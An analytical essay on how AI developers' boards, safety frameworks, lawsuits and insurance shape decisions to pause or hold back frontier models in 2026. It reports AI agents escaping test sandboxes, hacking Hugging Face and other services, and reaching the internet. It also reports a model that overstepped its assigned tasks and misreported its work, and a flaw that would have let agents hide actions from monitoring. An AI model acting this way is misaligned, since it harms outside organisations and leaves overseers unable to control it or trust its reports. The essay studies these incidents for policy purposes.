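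Suppliers could put pressure on Anthropic even if they had no votes. Amazon and Google, which each own more than $100 billion of the company, also sell computing, and several buyers in the private sale make or design chips. Microsoft, a supplier to OpenAI with a stake in its profits, helped defeat OpenAI's board. Anthropic deals with several large technology companies, so any one of them probably has less power over it than Microsoft had over OpenAI. But Anthropic's employees also own shares, and could threaten to leave if the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive. Israel's assurance that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic therefore seems too strong, because the trust makes a sudden dismissal less likely but would do little to help the board survive the reaction to one.

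The money from the listing gives the directors more room to be careful for now. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion, about one and a half times the $69.8 billion of committed purchases due within a year. A pause of a few months would be expensive but should not bankrupt the company. The pressure on the directors will probably grow, because the remaining commitments come to about $826 billion and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It will need much higher revenue to meet those commitments, and the board could put that revenue at risk if it holds back several models in a row.

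Gadinis thinks the pressure on a listed company to answer investors' questions could matter as much as its formal structure. American securities rules also require a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days, so Anthropic could not keep it secret if the trustees took their most drastic action and removed a director. But it would not necessarily have to report that the trustees had asked for a delay and the managers had refused.

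## What made AI developers pause, delay or weaken their safety rules

A dispute between Anthropic's trustees and its managers could stay private, but in 2026 several AI developers publicly paused training or held back models. Some had also weakened earlier promises to do so. These decisions cost or saved the companies money, so they are better evidence of what influences a developer than its charter or its chief executive's speeches.

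The main cause of the pauses was an attack in July. During a test, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The table lists the main decisions to hold something back, along with two decisions to loosen a rule.

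| Date | What changed | Trigger | Who decided | How long | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a risky model | Competition | Unclear | Open-ended | None; it may save money |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Competition | Probably the board | Open-ended | None; it avoids the cost of a pause |
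| Disclosed July 2026 | OpenAI suspended staff access to a long-running model | Failures during internal use | No board or committee named | Until it had better tests and training | Probably small |
| Disclosed August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training of its newest models | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Altman announced it; no board or committee named | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Large, by its own account |
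| August–September 2026 | OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, then limited access to its hacking abilities | OpenAI's own safety framework | No board or committee named | About four weeks; the limits outlasted the delay | Later and fewer sales |
| Disclosed August 2026 | Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Break-ins by its models during tests | No board or trust named | Several weeks | Slower research |
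| Disclosed September 2026 | Meta delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Zuckerberg disclosed it | Not disclosed | Later sales |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training and much other use of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | No board or committee named | 11 days | Lost research time |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | The head of safety systems explained it | October release cancelled | Sales of a finished or nearly finished model |

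### What OpenAI held back after the attack

OpenAI suspended access to a model trained to work on long tasks after staff using it encountered new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. It used these failures to design better tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack was much bigger. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller ones continued.

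OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the security work brings "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either. It does estimate that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout, so it mostly lost time rather than income, unlike the owner of an idle reactor.

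OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its own safety rules. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

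On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It began releasing Astra two days later, but planned at first to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work.

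The delay to Astra's release is probably the best example in favour of voluntary safety frameworks, because a rule written before the danger existed held back a valuable product. But OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had crossed the rule's threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. In one OpenAI test, the company's previous model tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. The British government's AI Security Institute later found that Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results may be right, but the institute's result became public only after the release.

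### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline got around OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and told the public on 25 September.

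During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. By then its wider review had led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

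*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

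OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while the pause was still in force. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, but that a more persistent model may also be more likely to do things nobody authorised.

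### Whether a board or committee made the difference

OpenAI's safety and security committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's trust can replace directors, but neither is publicly known to have used its power in any of these cases. OpenAI's posts about the August pause and Astra describe engineering changes in detail but do not mention the board or the committee. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) likewise attributes the explanation for shelving the model to Jain alone.

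This is only weak evidence that the committee did nothing, since outsiders may not be able to see its influence or that of Anthropic's trust. But a company that wanted to reassure the public would have had some reason to mention that an independent committee had approved its decisions.

The attack is enough to explain OpenAI's August pause, even if no committee played a part. It revealed that OpenAI had not been monitoring all the training and testing in which its models used tools, and continuing unchanged would have been reckless. Anthropic's case is similar. Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests after staff accidentally gave them internet access. In mid-August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August,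 it disclosed that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and several senior safety staff had left, including Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denied. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, says that even more researchers would have left without a pause. The threat of staff leaving, which helped to defeat OpenAI's board in 2023, may have made the company's managers more careful in 2026.

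Bad publicity is a less convincing explanation for the September pause. Counting back 11 days from 1 October puts the start of the pause at about 20 September, five days before OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident. But managers may have expected the incident to become known, and they knew what the July attack had done to the company's reputation.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most impressive of these decisions, because OpenAI gave up a planned release without any reported disaster involving the model. The timing was convenient, though. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, at a time when companies faced new pressure over how people could abuse their models. The model's faults would also have annoyed customers, since businesses do not want an agent that exceeds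 its instructions and then misreports its work. We can therefore learn little from the decision about what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that its customers liked.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jasper Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. Even if OpenAI's staff knew more about the model than any official did, they could have given a regulator the same test results, and a regulator would have had no sales to lose.

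The American government showed in June that it could restrict a model quickly. On 12 June it blocked Anthropic from offering Mythos to foreigners on national security grounds, and it lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model's abilities, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The wider release followed on 9 July. These restrictions did not depend on company directors having the courage to act, but they lasted only weeks, and the Mythos ban was meant to protect national security rather than people everywhere.

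### Promises to pause that became weaker

Competition also pushed companies to promise less on safety. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

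Anthropic went further in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously pledged to pause if a model's dangers outgrew its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier version of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the board probably approved this weaker rule. It is the only decision in the table that a board probably made.

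The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises the concern that the companies' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

The argument for making a safety promise conditional on what rivals do is much like the founders' argument for building the technology, which was that someone less careful would otherwise build it. A promise that managers would break under pressure also isn't worth much, and withdrawing it openly is more honest.

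A safety promise that binds a company only while its rivals also keep proper safeguards can easily lapse. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 20% chance in a given year of releasing a high-risk model without such safeguards. The chance that at least one of a company's four rivals does so is 59%. If all five have made conditional promises, the least careful developer can free the other four from theirs. These promises then protect the public mainly when competition is mild, which is when companies are least tempted to break them.

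This objection applies less to OpenAI's clause than to Anthropic's change, because OpenAI promised to stay safer than the rival, although being safer than the rival may still not be very safe.

Written pledges also did not reliably predict which companies would pause. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training even though its main competitor insisted that it did not need to. Sam Altman said the industry should coordinate on shared safety standards, but he did not wait for them. Hindustan Times reported that Dario Amodei's listing-day promise to take as long as safety required applies to both training and deployment. The promise gives no test that anyone else could use to tell when a pause is due.

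OpenAI has a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law. The framework says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but OpenAI largely judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The dangers covered include any incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting its older Preparedness Framework, which could make the rules stricter or looser.

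### Executives and employees who asked for a general slowdown

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to the first of these whatever others did. Altman agreed and promised to match it, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies have asked for outside intervention to slow the whole industry down.

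These requests make sense if each company, like the imaginary developers North and South, would lose by adopting a safeguard alone. Amodei and his co-founders can slow Anthropic, and Musk can slow SpaceX's AI work, but neither company can slow the other. The executives' support for a general slowdown is therefore some evidence that better boards would not be enough, because even a perfectly conscientious board controls only one company.

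Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat reported his remarks in September). He would have a good case if companies reliably did this, but outsiders know little about how long Meta's delay lasted or what caused it, and one delay cannot show what Meta would do if waiting meant losing most of its customers.

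Sceptics think AI companies that call for a slowdown benefit from doing so. A strict rule usually costs a large company a smaller share of its revenue than a small one. If complying costs $200 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $50 billion, but half for a start-up with $400 million. An agreement to slow down could also let the leading companies keep their positions while spending less on research, much as a cartel lets its members stop competing on price. And a warning that a product may be too powerful to release makes the product sound impressive, which helps a company that is about to sell shares.

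The sceptics can also point to some of the companies' behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI reassured the public while their companies' business conduct and positions on legislation suggested otherwise. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, as its *Pacing our model development* describes. This requirement would make the public safer if it worked, and it would also impose on OpenAI's competitors a burden that OpenAI had just accepted for itself.

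This explanation fits the employees less well. Many of them probably own shares in their companies, and a slowdown could easily reduce the shares' value. Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, though, and some of them may have expected nothing to come of it.

An executive may both fear a catastrophe and like the idea of a rule that hurts competitors. Outsiders can judge the proposed rule without knowing his motives. A rule would do little to protect the largest companies from competition if it exempted small developers until their models became dangerous and if inspectors could check that the largest companies complied.

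### How outsiders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 published safety frameworks from AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The 65 weighted criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal without inventing new measures.

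The median governance score was 20%, although combining the companies' best practices would have produced 75%. Most frameworks left it unclear who could make or veto the final decision, and used phrases such as "may consider" about steps as serious as a pause. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Evidence from banks suggests that lacking such an executive may be a serious gap, and it would be cheap to fill.

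The latest edition of the AI Safety Index came out in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The table gives the results for the five American developers.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− |
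| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | F |

OpenAI's grade from the Future of Life Institute had fallen from C+ since the previous winter and xAI's had fallen from D, while Meta's had risen from D. The institute's reviewers wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on whether a model is safe enough. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release against the executives' wishes. They found no procedure at xAI linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model.

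The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and some of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so a more sympathetic panel might have given higher grades. Mistral, a French developer that came last, objected that the index did not suit its open models, which users can download and modify. Neither Mistral nor xAI had answered the survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

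The grades also predicted little about the months that followed. The index used evidence only up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had by far the best grade for governance, but OpenAI announced more pauses. This may be because OpenAI had worse incidents and so had more reason to pause.

Scores for published rules also don't show whether companies follow them. Stelling and colleagues graded what the frameworks said, and Anthropic has since rewritten the one that ranked first. Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring whether companies kept their promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which compared the public conduct of 16 companies with promises made to the American government from 2023. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI did best with 83%. On protecting their models from theft, 11 companies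 scored zero. The study could count only what companies had disclosed, so some of the 11 may have had good security that they didn't make public.

In August, OpenAI said that after a top-priority alert, staff should pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. When an OpenAI agent reached the internet in September, the alert came promptly, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule may not have covered that alert, or staff may have missed the deadline. The public knows about the delay only because OpenAI disclosed it.

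## Lawsuits, damages and insurance

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI soon cited its disclosures about its escaping agents. By mid-November 2026, ten American states and dozens of private plaintiffs had sued the company, and four non-profits had asked a judge to stop five developers from building more capable models. Most of these suits rely on doctrines that courts developed for collisions, explosions and blocked roads.

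### What a victim has to prove

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured them as a result. Reasonable care can mean more than what competitors do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly did without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a missing safeguard merely by showing that its rivals lacked it too. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards for managing AI risk may already carry legal weight, because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable.

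Proving causation would often be harder. If a criminal used a model to help make a virus, the victims would have to show which model he used and that he would probably have failed without it. They would also have to persuade the court that his crime did not relieve the developer of responsibility. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and they want the same principle for AI. According to Athrappully (2026), a developer in California cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

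Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which few people engage in and which remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. A neighbour whose house collapses has to show only that the blast caused it. A court could treat training frontier models as abnormally dangerous, partly because only a handful of companies do it. A developer would object that AI is in common use, and OpenAI does describe ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool with hundreds of millions of users, but the court could accept that chatting is ordinary and still treat training as abnormally dangerous.

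Under both doctrines, a company normally pays only after an injury, and only as much as it has, so neither does much about a disaster that would cost trillions of dollars or leave nobody alive to sue.

Public nuisance is more promising for harm that has not happened yet. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as using a road or breathing clean air. A government can sue without naming an injured person, and a judge can order the defendant to stop. But the judge has to weigh the danger against the usefulness of the activity, and courts disagree about how far the doctrine reaches. In 2019 three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint in homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the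 sale of lawful products.

### Charging a small accident for a large risk

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, because courts cannot collect enough afterwards. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the company can afford to pay for, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct had risked.

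Suppose a developer releases an AI agent with weak controls. There is a 10% chance of an accident that leads to a successful lawsuit, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $5 trillion, none of which the victims could collect. The expected uncollectable loss is $500 million. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, the punitive damages must also average $500 million. The developer pays them in only one case out of ten, so the award in that case must be $5 billion. In symbols, the basic calculation is

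award = q·U / p

where q is the chance of the catastrophe, U is the part of the loss that nobody could collect, and p is the chance of a successful lawsuit over a smaller accident. If the company could pay $1 trillion towards the disaster, U would be $4 trillion and the award $4 billion. If the chance of a successful lawsuit were only 5%, the award would have to be $10 billion, for the same reason that Coffee's fines had to rise when convictions became less likely.

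Weil's full proposal would also increase the award when the precautions that could have prevented the accident would have made the catastrophe less likely. A developer would face a large award if its agent escaped from a test and hacked a stranger's servers, but little or none if its chatbot invented a scandal about a local politician. Without this adjustment, a developer could avoid much of the liability by making its chatbot more accurate and leaving its agents as dangerous as before.

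The attack on Hugging Face is close to an ideal case for the proposal. It had an identifiable victim, OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and the failure was a small version of the loss of control that people fear. Ordinary compensation would mainly cover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, an amount that would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size.

A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of a hundred. If a jury put the chance at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award in the example would be $500 billion. Many developers could not pay that, so the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil can reply that courts now in effect put the chance at zero, and that a rough estimate would be better. That is a good reply about incentives, but developers could reasonably complain if two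 juries gave awards a hundred times apart for the same conduct.

American courts may also lack the power to do this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, a condition Weil would drop. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the accident did $50 million of damage, a $5 billion award would be a hundred times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not parties to the case.

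Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But the potential loss in that case was in the millions and fell mainly on the company that sued. A legislature could authorise the awards Weil proposes and drop the requirement of malice, but it could not remove a constitutional limit.

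The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first. Careless handling of an AI agent will probably cause several such accidents, but a model that can help make biological weapons might cause none before the first successful attack.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil also recommends compulsory liability insurance, one of Shavell's remedies for companies that cannot pay damages. Premiums make a company pay for a distant risk this year. Because the insurer expects to pay for accidents, it also has reason to inspect the company's safeguards and charge less if they are good.

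But the insurer considers only the losses it has promised to cover. If it covered the first $10 billion of a $5 trillion disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, it would expect to pay $1 million. Even a premium several times that amount would be tiny compared with the expected harm of $500 million. Weil's two remedies may also conflict. California does not let companies insure against punitive damages, so an insurer there would have no reason to include them in its price.

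Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the worst possible accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy insurance and limited what they could owe. The act now requires $500 million of cover for a large reactor site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every such reactor in the country contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which makes roughly $16 billion available in total. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond that. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion.

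Kierans and colleagues observe that the arrangement pays victims quickly, but that capping liability does not limit the damage. They suggest that a similar cap could reward AI developers for meeting certified safety standards. This might appeal to a small company, but it could make a rich one less careful. A $16 billion cap would remove most of what a developer worth $1 trillion could lose in court, and would cover about 0.3% of the damage from a $5 trillion disaster.

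The shared contributions are a better feature to copy. Every nuclear operator may have to pay for an accident at someone else's plant, so each has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. After a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, the American industry set up an institute that inspects and rates plants, and a poor rating can raise the owner's property insurance premiums. AI developers with a common fund would have more reason to agree on safety rules and check that their rivals followed them.

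Some insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks altogether. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that companies including W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, has published optional exclusions for generative AI. One worry is that a flaw in one popular model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses at once, which seldom happens with risks such as factory fires.

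Anthropic reportedly stated in a filing with the SEC on 10 November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophe. Athrappully takes this from the non-profits' complaint, which cites the filing. The claim is plausible, since all American property and casualty insurers together have a little over $1 trillion in reserve for unexpected losses of every kind, including hurricanes. Compulsory insurance could improve precautions against accidents costing up to perhaps tens of billions of dollars. Above that level, a developer would struggle to find an insurer.

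### Asking judges to stop development

Because money cannot repair the worst outcomes, several plaintiffs have asked courts to intervene before they happen. The table lists the main suits.

| Suit | Legal basis | Main orders sought | Status when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman, June 2026 | Deceptive practices, negligence, failure to warn, public nuisance | No new models without independent safeguards and approval; no ChatGPT for minors | Request for a temporary order pending on 12 November |
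| Eight states against OpenAI, 14 October | Consumer protection, public nuisance | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they share human values; penalties and damages | No ruling reported by mid-November |
| Four non-profits against five developers, 12 November | California's unfair competition law | No models more capable than each company's current best; no AI directing AI research by itself | No ruling reported by 13 November |
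| California against OpenAI, 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Changes to how OpenAI develops and tests models; surrender of profits; penalties | No ruling reported by 17 November |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI after prosecutors examined conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* lists the legal claims, which mostly concern what ChatGPT does to its users and what OpenAI tells them. On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary order that would go much further than these claims by stopping OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval.

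WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) describes his 39-page motion, which makes clever use of Altman's support for a slowdown. In it, the attorney general argues that the defendants have asked the government to "tie them to the mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. But Altman had called for the whole industry to slow down, not for OpenAI to stop alone. A judge may also doubt that a ban on new models is the right remedy for a chatbot's bad advice. The requests to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop misleading advertising fit the original claims better.

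The eight states are Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and each sued in its own courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), written by three lawyers, summarises the states' theory that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. States had made a similar argument against Meta before its child-safety settlement. As in Florida, the boldest request goes well beyond the users' injuries. According to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the states want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show they are aligned with human values. Researchers have no accepted test for such alignment, and a court order has to be clear enough for the defendant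 to know whether it is obeying. The courts could also rule differently from one another.

The non-profits are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, so theirs is the only one of the four cases in which the plaintiffs seek to bind all the main American developers at once. Nagle explains in *Just the Docs* that they bring a single claim under California's unfair competition law, on the theory that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

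Much of the non-profits' evidence is the executives' own warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance that things go disastrously wrong. These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they do not prove that any particular model is a nuisance today.

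Private plaintiffs also have to show that they are entitled to sue. Californian voters decided in 2004 that only public officials and people who have lost money or property can sue under the unfair competition law. The non-profits argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the case may survive this objection. The judge could still decline to rule on the ground that a freeze on a whole industry is a matter for legislators. Even if the non-profits won, the leading companies would keep their lead, because each company would have to stop at its own best model, and foreign developers could carry on.

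California's case is narrower, and probably stronger, because it concerns events that have already happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment they could escape, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring. The state does not ask the court to end frontier development, and as a public authority it does not need to have lost money to sue.

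The orders about testing would probably matter more than the financial penalties, which could be trivial or large depending on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of the 80 occasions when OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents as a violation, OpenAI's company and foundation would owe $200,000 each. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading communication separately, as Californian courts have sometimes done.

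OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This objection has some force, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems. California has a financial interest in the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general sued anyway, but the state's financial interest may make it reluctant to seek anything as drastic as a freeze.

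Companies may also be sued for slowing AI development. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a court may not accept safety as a defence. The risk of being sued gives executives another reason to want a government to order a slowdown, or at least to approve one.

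The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed in September that it was investigating the AI industry. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny. The demands are not accusations, but the FTC can eventually sue over unfair or deceptive practices. Its settlements often bind a company for twenty years, so one covering how to contain AI agents could outlast several generations of models.

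### Whether lawsuits change what developers do

The best evidence that lawsuits change how AI companies behave comes from cases about children who used chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company announced new protections for minors at about the same time, and a year later it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later and introduced them the following month. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT for Teens, which *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes as a set of features with stronger guardrails.

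The timing suggests that the lawsuits had an effect, but companies were also under pressure from journalists, senators, the FTC and Californian legislators, who all took up the subject in 2025. OpenAI had already introduced reminders to take a break from long conversations a few weeks before the Raine family sued.

Florida's September motion did not cause OpenAI to pause training its most capable models, though the June lawsuit may have made OpenAI's managers more cautious. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training, but OpenAI had already announced the pause three days before the filing. It resumed training on 1 October, while the motion was still undecided.

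The self-harm cases had features that suits over catastrophic risk usually lack. Each had a named victim and a family willing to sue, and saved conversations showed exactly what the chatbot had written. Parental controls are also cheap for a company that earns most of its money from adults. A freeze on new models would cost a frontier developer far more, so the developer would spend far more fighting it, and the people it would protect cannot yet show any injury. The attack on Hugging Face falls between the two. Its victim was easy to identify and better containment is affordable, so lawsuits may well improve how developers test their agents without much affecting which models they build.

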